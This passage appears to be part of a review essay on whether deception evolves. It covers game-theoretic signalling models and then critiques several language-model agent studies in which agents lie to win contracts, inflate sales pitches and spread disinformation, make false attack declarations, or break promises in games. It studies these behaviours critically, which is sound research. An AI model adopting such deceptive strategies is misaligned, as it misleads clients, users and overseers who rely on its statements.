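*Emergent Deception and Skepticism via Theory of Mind* (Schulz, Alon and colleagues, 2023) describes, step by step, a race between deception and detection in a simulated buyer and seller. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) gives a fuller account. The simulation has no evolutionary selection, and the agents meet only once, so they can't learn from experience with each other. Each works out its best action by simulating an opponent one level less sophisticated than itself.

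The buyer first walks to an apple or an orange and eats it, earning the value it places on that fruit minus the distance. The seller sees which fruit the buyer chose and how far away it was, but not how much the buyer likes it. The seller then sets a price for each fruit, and the buyer buys one, earning its value minus the price. The seller earns the price. The buyer's values for the two fruits add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices.

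The simplest buyer picks whichever fruit is worth more to it minus the distance, without considering the seller. If the buyer walks 8 steps for an apple, a seller that understands this can infer that the buyer values the apple at 8 or more, and charge just under 8.

A more sophisticated buyer anticipates the inference. Suppose the apple is 1 step away and the orange 9, and the buyer values the apple at 0.5 and the orange at 9.5. Leaving out the small random element in the agents' choices, the two options work out roughly as follows:

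| First choice | Earned on the walk | Price of the orange | Earned on the purchase | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange (honest) | 0.5 | 9 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Apple (bluff) | −0.5 | 5 | 4.5 | 4 |

After the bluff, the seller believes only that the apple is worth more than 1 to the buyer, which is false, and it charges about 5 for either fruit. The buyer gains 3 and the seller loses 4, so this is selfish malicious deception. The researchers did not supply the bluff as a strategy, but they gave the buyer an accurate model of the seller to plan with.

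The seller at the next level expects bluffing. It knows that this kind of buyer takes a very close apple whichever fruit it prefers, so it ignores that choice and prices the two fruits equally. If the buyer walks a long way for a fruit, the seller treats this as strong evidence of the buyer's preference, since few buyers would go so far to mislead it.

A suspicious seller earns less than it would from an honest buyer. In the example, a seller that ignores the buyer's choice still charges about 5 for the orange, because it has no better guide to the buyer's tastes. The buyer now conceals its preference instead of creating a false belief, but it pays the same price.

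The most sophisticated buyer that Alon and colleagues simulated could manage only small further tricks, and only when the two fruits were about equally far away. Otherwise, it behaved much like the first bluffer. The researchers conclude that the benefits of deeper reasoning level off, at least in settings like this one.

Deeper reasoning also takes much more computation. The number of planning problems an agent must solve grows as mⁿ, where m is the number of opponent types it considers and n is its reasoning level. With three types, it solves 9 problems at level 2 and 81 at level 4. Alon and colleagues cite an estimate that people reason about 1.6 levels deep on average.

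Extra sophistication can even be harmful. These sellers always assume the buyer is exactly one level below them, so a suspicious seller misreads a naive buyer. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* reports simulations in which overly cautious agents came to believe sincere partners were tricking them, and did worse as a result. In an evolving population, such losses would favour more trusting agents whenever deceivers became rare, which would give deceivers another opportunity.

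### How a race ends

Song and colleagues provide a simple way to compare the possible endings. Their game, which Sarkadi and Lewis introduced in 2024, has deceivers, truth-tellers and investigators, which tell the truth and also check others. Deceiving a truth-teller is worth β, deceiving costs θ, and investigating costs γ. Payoffs measure relative advantage, so whatever one agent gains the other loses. With β = 0.5 and γ = 0.25, they are:

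| | Meeting a deceiver | Meeting a truth-teller | Meeting an investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A deceiver earns | 0 | 0.5 − θ | 0.25 − θ |
| A truth-teller earns | θ − 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| An investigator earns | θ − 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |

If θ is below 0.25, deceivers beat both other types and take over. No signals are then worth heeding, so any listener able to ignore them should. If θ is above 0.5, truth-tellers beat both other types and take over. Between these values, deceivers beat truth-tellers, truth-tellers beat investigators because they don't spend effort on checking, and investigators beat deceivers. Song and colleagues simulated 900 agents and found the resulting cycle at θ = 0.4, whether agents met everyone, only their neighbours on a lattice, or their contacts in a scale-free network, where a few agents have many links.

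In a well-mixed population under the replicator equation, the shares circle around a balance point, where

- deceivers make up γ/β of the population;
- truth-tellers make up (θ − γ)/β;
- investigators make up (β − θ)/β.

With θ = 0.4, this gives 50% deceivers, 30% truth-tellers and 20% investigators. If the payoff lost by investigating is halved, the share of deceivers falls to 25% and that of truth-tellers rises to 55%. Reducing this loss therefore reduces deception here, but can't end it while any loss remains. If θ, the payoff lost by deceiving, rises to 0.45, deceivers still make up half the population, and truth-tellers replace some of the investigators.

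Song and colleagues also added what they call an exposure penalty, ε, and report that it shifted the cycle towards deceivers and investigators without ending it. But in their formula, a deceiver that meets an investigator earns (1 − ε)(γ − θ). Deceiving costs more than investigating throughout the cycle, so this payoff is a loss, and a higher ε makes it smaller. Raising ε to 0.8 cuts the loss from 0.15 to 0.03 and moves the balance to 66% deceivers. The result is therefore weak evidence about real penalties. If investigators instead inflicted a loss of 0.5, the balance would be 29% deceivers and 59% truth-tellers.

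The researchers then fixed some agents' strategies permanently, to represent AI systems committed to telling the truth or to investigating. Fixed truth-tellers increased deception among the other agents, and fixed investigators increased truth-telling:

| Population | Fixed truth-tellers: peak share of deceivers | Fixed investigators: peak share of truth-tellers |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice | 85%, with 13% fixed | 66%, with 29% fixed |
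| Scale-free network | 89%, with 2% fixed | 74%, with 1% fixed |
| Everyone meets everyone | 70%, with 30% fixed | 80%, with 20% fixed |

The payoffs explain the last row. Once truth-tellers make up more than 30% of a well-mixed population, investigators lose so much by checking them that deceivers always earn more than investigators do. When investigators make up more than 20%, truth-telling always earns more than deceiving, and ordinary agents benefit from the deterrent without bearing the losses from checking.

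Song and colleagues conclude that adding more fixed agents beyond the peak weakens their effect, but this may partly reflect how the percentages were calculated. They describe the percentages as shares of the agents that could still change, yet 70% and 80% are exactly the shares of the whole population that were not fixed. If the percentages are shares of the whole population, every agent that could change had already adopted the strategy at the peak, and the later decline only reflects the smaller number of such agents.

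Permanent investigators can produce honesty here because selection can't remove them when deceivers become rare. They also detect every deceiver, and the deceivers never improve. In a race like the one in the Evolutionary Deception Game, the investigators would dominate only until some deceivers matched their level of reasoning.

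## Language-model agents under competitive selection

In most of these models, deceivers picked an option that the modeller had written. Agents built on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can write any message, so nobody has to supply the lie. Researchers have begun to make such agents compete to see whether they deceive, and some report that deception evolves on its own. The agents do lie without being told to, but it is much less clear that their lying evolved, because most of the experiments lack inheritance or selection, and all of the agents knew how to lie before they started.

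### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) make the boldest claim, that competition produces the "spontaneous emergence of deception as an evolutionarily stable strategy". They wrote 50 scenarios in which two agents bid for a client's contract. In one, a clothing brand wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder, a junior developer, charges at least $3,500 but needs at least 21 days. The other, a senior architect, needs only 10 days but charges at least $6,500. Neither can meet both limits, so an honest bidder has to admit a shortcoming.

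The client sees only the bidders' statements and is prompted to check whether each bidder explicitly promised to meet the requirements. An auditor compares every statement with the bidder's true profile but does not affect the outcome. GPT-4o played both the client and the auditor. In a sample of 50 sessions, human experts agreed with its choice of winner 96% of the time. The bidders were six of the leading models of October 2025.

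Ying and colleagues use "self-evolution" for what happens between sessions. After five rounds of bidding, an agent reads the record, works out why it won or lost, and rewrites its own instructions. On the neutral path, the prompt gives no advice about honesty. In the main test only one of the two bidders rewrote its instructions, and it did so once. These are the results when the prompt neither allowed nor forbade deception:

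| Model | Win rate, before and after | Sessions with a falsehood | Deceptive turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.06 → 0.48 | 0.94 → 0.98 | 0.64 → 0.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.04 → 0.36 | 0.90 → 0.96 | 0.54 → 0.70 |
| Grok 4 | 0.10 → 0.40 | 0.86 → 0.90 | 0.36 → 0.48 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.08 → 0.44 | 0.88 → 0.94 | 0.52 → 0.68 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.02 → 0.32 | 0.88 → 0.92 | 0.44 → 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.04 → 0.20 | 0.84 → 0.92 | 0.40 → 0.60 |

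Every model won more often and lied more often after rewriting, but another result from the same experiment suggests that the extra lies didn't win the contracts. When the researchers gave GPT-5 permission to deceive, without rewriting, its share of deceptive turns rose from 0.64 to 0.78, the same increase as with rewriting, but its win rate only rose from 0.06 to 0.08. DeepSeek's share of deceptive turns rose the most after rewriting, and its win rate rose the least. Ying and colleagues think the agents learned to tell better lies. That is possible, but counting false claims can't show whether the agents told better lies or made better bids.

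The "before" figures are also a doubtful baseline. They come from sessions in which each bidder spoke only once, and the client seems to have rejected both bids in most of these, since GPT-5 won 6% of them as first bidder and 4% as second. In longer debates the two bidders' win rates always add up to 100%, so some of the improvement may come from the change of format. Without any rewriting, GPT-5 won 16% to 18% of its debates against Gemini and Grok and made false claims in 34% to 38% of its turns. Winning and lying both rose from these levels too, but the opponents may not have been the same.

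The measures are also inconsistent. When a session has only one turn, the share of sessions with a falsehood should equal the share of turns with a falsehood, but for GPT-5 the figures are 0.94 and 0.64. The auditor must have counted something other than what the published definitions describe, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

### A strategy that nobody tried to invade

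Ying and colleagues didn't test whether a rare alternative strategy could invade, so they can't show that deception is evolutionarily stable. Their experiment had no population in which successful bidders multiplied. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes the bidders' self-evolution as an individual process without selection at the population level. Stability is also a long-term property, and Ying and colleagues stopped after one rewrite to avoid long-term drift.

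The missing test would be a simple experiment that pits deceptive bidders against honest ones after both have adapted to the market. If the client always picks one of two bidders, deceptive bidders win half of their contests against each other on average. Deception is then evolutionarily stable against a given honest strategy only if honest bidders win less than half of their contests against deceptive ones.

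Deception was already common at the start of the experiment. Before any rewriting, at least 84% of sessions contained a falsehood, even though the prompt didn't mention deception. Rewriting made deception somewhat more common. The setting itself also favours false promises, because the profiles fall short of the requirements and the client judges promises that it can't check.

A separate test compared different kinds of advice in ten scenarios where deception was allowed. On the honesty-guided path, agents were prompted to be the best option and not to lie, because being caught would ruin their reputation. Gemini won every bid on this path, but Gemini and Kimi still made false claims in about 40% of their turns. They made 5.3 to 5.4 false claims per session, more than the 3.7 or so on the neutral path. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher count as the "rhetorical intensity" that honesty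 requires, although they define the measure as a count of deceptive claims. The comparison shows that agents can win with fewer deceptive turns, but it doesn't show that they can win without deception.

The best evidence for this view is that deception transferred better to new situations than honesty did. Strategies developed in one scenario were tested in nine others. Agents with no adapted strategy won between 11% and 22% of the time. Gemini and Qwen won every time with strategies from the deception-guided path, while Qwen won 67% of the time with its honesty-guided strategy. This makes sense because a bidder can promise what the client wants in any industry, but must know its own strengths to make a good honest case. If nobody checks such promises, an agent that adapts to many markets would have a reason to favour lying.

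However, the prompt on the deception-guided path instructed agents to win at all costs and described ethics as secondary, so it supplied these strategies, at least in outline. The test is also small. A 67% win rate is equivalent to six wins in nine scenarios, so the gap between Qwen's two strategies may depend on three scenarios.

Ying and colleagues also argue that the lies were deliberate. On the neutral path, Gemini chose deception in its reflections in 80% of turns and Qwen in 60%, and when asked to judge their own statements, the agents flagged every falsehood the auditor had found. After deception-guided rewriting, Gemini flagged only 67% of them and Qwen 70%. The researchers call this self-deception, but the agents may equally have changed what they were willing to call deception, as when Kimi described misleading statements as standard "bluffing".

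The client never changes. It doesn't find out that the shop will be a week late, and the next client doesn't hear about it. With falsehoods in more than 84% of sessions, clients that could learn or evolve would probably start to demand proof or ignore promises, as listeners do in the signalling models, so a strategy that is stable against the fixed client may not last.

### Training on what an audience prefers

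In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) changed the models themselves instead of their instructions. A small model, either Qwen3-8B or Llama-3.1-8B, wrote two sales pitches for the same product. Twenty simulated customers, all played by GPT-4o-mini, commented on the pitches and each chose one. El and Zou then trained the model to produce text like the pitch that most customers preferred. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. They used the same method for candidates' campaign statements and for social media posts about news articles.

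This is closer to natural selection than a bidder's reflections are. Messages vary, the audience selects some of them, and the model's later messages inherit their features, even if nothing in the process identifies why they won. The headline results pair each competitive gain with an increase in harmful content, which GPT-4o detected:

| Setting | Gain | Increase in harmful content |
|---|---|---|
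| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour |

The two columns use different scales. The gains are percentage points above an even split against the untrained model, so "6.3% more sales" means winning 56.3% of contests. The increases in harmful content are relative. Deceptive sales pitches rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, or from roughly 23 pitches to 27 if the model wrote one for each of the 1,024 test products. Chance could easily produce that difference. Disinformation on social media rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts to 49, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

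Only the social media figures all come from the same model and training method. The 6.3% gain in sales comes from Llama trained only on customers' choices, which increased its deceptive pitches by 5.7%. The 14.0% increase in deceptive pitches comes from Llama trained with text feedback. In the elections row, the gain comes from Llama and the increases in harmful content come from Qwen.

Across both models and methods, harmful content increased in 18 of 20 comparisons, but harmful content and success did not always increase together. Llama's social media disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53% with text feedback, although its posts became more popular. Qwen's deceptive sales pitches rose from 0.91% to 1.43% when it trained on choices alone, while its sales rose by only 0.08 points. Deception in the functional sense requires a benefit to the deceiver, so if those false claims produced no sales,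 they were a by-product of training and not deception in that sense.

A simple calculation shows how strongly the audience would have to favour lies. Suppose that a share p of messages are false, and that a false message beats a true one with probability w. If each contest pits two random messages against each other, the share of winning messages that are false is

p² + 2p(1 − p)w.

For Llama's deceptive pitches to rise from 2.28% to 2.60% in this way, w would have to be about 57%, a modest advantage. Even if false messages always won, one round of choosing between two messages would not quite double their share. Qwen's social media disinformation almost tripled, so training must have done more than copy the proportion of falsehoods in the winning posts. Perhaps it reinforced a dramatic style that makes invented details more likely.

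Simulated customers may be easier to fool than real ones, but people also preferred the trained Llama's pitches to the untrained model's, in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). The study does not show whether the few deceptive pitches contributed to this preference. The audience was fixed, like the client in the bidding experiment, so it couldn't become more sceptical as disinformation increased.

### False declarations of attack

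Agents can also mislead one another, as in the simulated society of Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* They placed 20 agents, all running GPT-5-mini, on a network and let them build industry and armies for up to 40 turns. An agent with a larger army than its neighbour can attack and take some of its industry. Industry and armies also use up a shared biosphere, and everyone loses if it runs out. (The researchers misled the agents too, by telling them that they could restore the biosphere when they couldn't.)

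Each turn, agents could announce whom they would attack next, if anyone. Bhandary and colleagues compared about 18,700 announcements with what the agents did on the following turn. Without permission to lie, 44% of announcements turned out to be false, and with permission, 65% did. They sorted the false ones into three types:

- A bluff announces an attack that never comes. By subtraction, bluffs made up about 26% of announcements without permission and 30% with it.
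- A diversion names one target and attacks another. Diversions doubled from 17% to 34%.
- A backstab promises peace and then attacks. Backstabs made up only about 0.4% to 2% of announcements.

The 44% figure probably overestimates lying, because a false announcement may be an abandoned plan. An agent that names a target may find on the next turn that someone else has already plundered it, or that its own army has shrunk. Permission to lie doubled the diversions, so at least some of them were probably strategic, but the researchers did not measure how often agents changed their minds. Malicious deception also requires that neighbours believe the announcements and lose something by doing so, and the researchers measured neither.

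When agents were allowed to lie, their average survival rate rose from 26% to 40%, or from 32% to 47% if they could see one another's past truthfulness. Seeing this record made backstabs rarer but left the overall rate of false announcements about the same.

Nothing evolves in this society, because agents do not reproduce or copy successful neighbours, and their prompts stay the same. The lies are "emergent" in the sense that the prompt did not ask for them. Bhandary and colleagues suggest adding evolutionary updating in future work.

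### Societies that imitate or reproduce

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, did include imitation, across 2,000 generations. They simulated 512 users, each with an AI assistant that ran on one of three models and had either a "collective" or a "selfish" instruction. The model described a strategy in words, then turned it into a program. After each generation, users compared their payoffs with those of random others and tended to copy the model and instruction of anyone doing better. Selection was moderate, since a user with the lowest possible payoff (0) copied one with the highest (1) only 73% of the time.

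Selfish instructions took over when the assistants played in large groups, and everyone did badly. Welfare here runs from 0% for the worst possible total to 100% for the best:

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying into a common pool | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Preventing a shared disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
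| Harvesting a shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

The assistants were anonymous and could not communicate, so they had no way to lie. The experiment shows that imitation can spread harmful instructions among language-model agents, but the agents that followed them free-rode openly instead of deceiving others.

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are We Moral?*, gave their agents both children and conversation. Eight agents, two of each moral type, hunted, gathered, fought and exchanged messages in a prehistoric society. One type cared only about itself, another about its family, a third about those who reciprocated, and the last about everyone. Children inherited their parents' type without mutation. The researchers counted how often each type still had living members after 80 steps:

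| Setting | Runs | Everyone | Reciprocators | Family | Self |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce resources | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to talk | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Hidden types | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Selfish agents that pretended to be generous died out in all four runs with hidden types, even though hiding the types should have helped them, because their aggression soon exposed them. Family-minded agents did better, since others mistook their help for general kindness until they noticed that it went only to family. An agent could gain the benefits of deception this way without making a false statement. But Zhou and colleagues report survival, not how often messages were false, so the experiment can't show whether lying spread. Luck may also explain much of the difference between types, since each type had two founders and some settings had only four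 runs.

Pilgrim and colleagues provided the clearest example of selection on language-model agents, though their agents competed in a market and did not talk to each other. Twenty agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved arithmetic problems. The market replaced bankrupt agents with copies of the five most profitable ones, and a language model rewrote the copies' prompts. The agents never learned how they were paid or how well they were doing, so they could not plan around either. When the market penalised wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in 25 rounds. When it charged for the length of answers, accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, because shorter answers left out the working.

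In the second market, accuracy fell even though mistakes were never rewarded, because selection acted on length, which was linked to accuracy. False claims might spread in a similar way if they tend to come with a persuasive style. That would fit the rise in Qwen's deceptive pitches without a rise in sales.

Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a control in which they removed agents at random and rewrote the prompts as before. Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%, although with only ten runs the change was not statistically significant. Rewriting by a language model may therefore shift behaviour in a particular direction even without selection. Ying and colleagues had no such control. To show that winning and losing made the bidders more deceptive, they would need to compare those bidders with others that rewrote their instructions after random results.

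### Inheritance and conversation together

Two experiments from late 2026 come closer to testing this because they combine free conversation, measured lying and something that lasts from one generation to the next. In *Communication Shapes Collective Inference in Self-Adapting LLM Societies* (Huang and Xiao, 2026), societies of 8 to 100 agents, all running Claude Haiku 4.5, played the party game Mafia. A few players are secretly mafia and kill a citizen each night. Each day, the whole group discusses who the mafia might be and votes to eliminate someone. After each game, agents rewrote their private strategy notes and passed them on to the next generation, for up to 60 generations.

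Mafia players had a strong incentive to lie, but they rarely did, and those who claimed to be citizens were voted out more often than those who did not. In the first games with open discussion, 91% of citizens said they were citizens, compared with only 30% of mafia. Players voted out mafia on the first day three times as often as they would have by chance. Within two generations, citizens had stopped announcing their role, so silence became a weaker sign that a player was mafia. Citizens may have stopped because announcing their role had attracted mafia attacks at night.

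The mafia became harder to detect without having to lie more, because honest players went quiet. The robots with blue lamps also shared less information over time, but in their case the robots at the food were hiding it from competitors. Huang and Xiao stress that their societies involve no selection. Every lineage of notes continues whether its owners win or lose, so success does not make a lie more likely to spread.

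Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, calculated the effects of selection among agents running the small model Gemma 3 12B. Each agent had one of three hidden personas. Neutral agents maximise their payoff, benevolent agents avoid exploiting others, and deceptive agents mislead others for their own benefit. Pairs played 30 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with free messages between rounds. The program reversed 10% of moves at random, so an agent could blame a betrayal on an accident.

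Deceptive agents broke 84% of their promises to cooperate, neutral agents 1.1% and benevolent agents none. The researchers knew what each agent had meant to do before the random reversals, so they could separate broken promises from accidents, unlike Bhandary and colleagues. The average payoffs per round were:

| | Against neutral | Against deceptive | Against benevolent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral earns | 2.33 | 1.55 | 1.84 |
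| Deceptive earns | 1.69 | 1.45 | 1.63 |
| Benevolent earns | 2.34 | 1.68 | 1.90 |

Deceptive agents do worst against every kind of partner. In a population with equal shares of each type, they earn 1.59 on average, compared with 1.91 for neutral agents and 1.97 for benevolent ones, so their share falls to zero under the replicator equation. Their partners soon stop cooperating, which harms both sides. Two benevolent agents earn 1.90 each, but when a benevolent agent is paired with a deceiver, it earns 1.68 and the deceiver earns 1.63. The persona's instructions describe selfish deception, but in this game the lies are spiteful in effect, because they harm the partner without benefiting the deceiver.

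The opposite happened in a four-player game in which everyone can harvest apples but someone has to clean up to keep them growing. When agents could exchange messages, a single deceiver among three benevolent agents earned 7.13 per round, while the others earned 1.38 each. Without messages, the deceiver earned 3.76 and the others 2.14 each, so messaging nearly doubled the deceiver's payoff. Groups that mixed only neutral and benevolent agents averaged 2.1 to 2.2 per member with messages, so a rare deceiver would also do much better than cooperators elsewhere in the population. Cooperators in pairs can stop rewarding a liar, but in this game they can't stop one from harvesting the apples.

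Both results concern whether deception persists, since the researchers wrote the deceptive persona and no agent could acquire it. The same is true of *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), which used the replicator equation to compare cooperative, deceptive and plain payoff-maximising agents running Kimi K2. In its Coin Game, the plain maximisers took over from almost any starting mixture. The neutral agents of Tirapongprasert and colleagues are more informative about how deception arises. They were free to lie and had the goal of maximising their payoff, but they almost always kept their promises. Agents in the bidding experiment had a similar goal and lied in most sessions. The two experiments used different models, but they also gave agents different incentives, because a bidder never has to deal with a disappointed client.

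No experiment among these has everything that an evolutionary test of lying requires:

| Experiment | What carries over | Does success make it spread? | Free messages | Counts lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues | Rewritten instructions | No | Yes | Yes |
| El and Zou | Trained model | Yes, through preferred messages | Yes, to an audience | Yes |
| Bhandary and colleagues | Nothing | No | No, only declarations | Yes |
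| Willis and colleagues | Model and attitude | Yes | No | No |
| Zhou and colleagues | Moral type | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pilgrim and colleagues | Prompts | Yes | No | No |
| Huang and Xiao | Strategy notes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tirapongprasert and colleagues | Assigned persona | Yes, in a calculation | Yes | Yes |

El and Zou come closest to testing whether malicious deception evolves on its own, but they trained each model once for a fixed audience, and the models never had to respond to one another's lies. The agents in Tirapongprasert and colleagues' study do respond to one another's lies, but deceivers can't arise by mutation.

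### What the agents already knew

Even an experiment with all of these features would face a problem that the robot experiments avoided by starting from random genomes. Language models are trained on enormous amounts of human text, including sales talk, spy novels, poker guides and discussions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. When an agent first overstates its experience to a client, it is using a method that people have described many times. The experimenter did not list that lie as an option, but the model's training text had already supplied something like a list of such methods. A false promise to a client is therefore a supplied strategy, if the test is whether the experimenter could have pointed to the deceptive strategy in advance.

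Researchers have already debated whether a behaviour other than deception arises among language-model agents on its own or is copied from their training text. Ashery and colleagues reported that agents spontaneously develop shared conventions in a naming game, which rewards pairs for choosing the same word. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the models may recognise the game from their training text and reproduce its known outcome. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), from the team that ran the experiment, argues that this concern is important but doesn't rule out genuine group dynamics. It cites results such as biases that arise collectively and the ability of a critical mass of agents to overturn a convention.

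The reply is reasonable for conventions, since a model may know the game without knowing which word a particular group will settle on. It is weaker for deception, because a single agent can lie without any group dynamics. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine leading models on 1,532 tasks in 28 professional scenarios. Inducements to deceive increased deception across models and kinds of task, even in models that otherwise seldom deceived. These tests involved no selection, so agents that lie more under competition may be responding to an incentive in a way they already know.

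The description of a situation can also matter more than its payoffs. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed two agents with little energy next to each other, with no food in sight. GPT-4o attacked its neighbour in 83.3% of trials, but in only 16.7% when the prompt called the situation a game. (These percentages are consistent with five and one out of six trials, so the exact rates are uncertain.) The researchers attribute the aggression to patterns the models learned in training. One agent apologised and announced its attack before carrying it out, so hostility toward a rival doesn't always involve deception.

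In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the influence of training text directly by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on different mixtures of documents. Adding more texts about AI systems that misbehave made the models misbehave more. Adding more texts about well-behaved AI systems cut their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but didn't remove them. Two populations of agents could thus start a simulation with very different tendencies because their models were trained on different texts.

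Prior knowledge matters less for whether deception lasts than for how it starts. If liars earn more than honest agents and others copy them, lying will spread. To measure that effect, an experiment could start with agents that hardly ever lie, such as the neutral agents of Tirapongprasert and colleagues, and let them talk freely. The prompts of high earners would spread with random rewriting, as in the market of Pilgrim and colleagues, while a control population would have the same rewriting but random survival. If lying increased more under selection than in the control, the difference would be due to selection. Repeating the experiment with models trained on different texts, as Tice and colleagues did, would show how much the result depends on what the agents had read. The experiment couldn't show that lying first arose through selection, because the models would already be able to lie.
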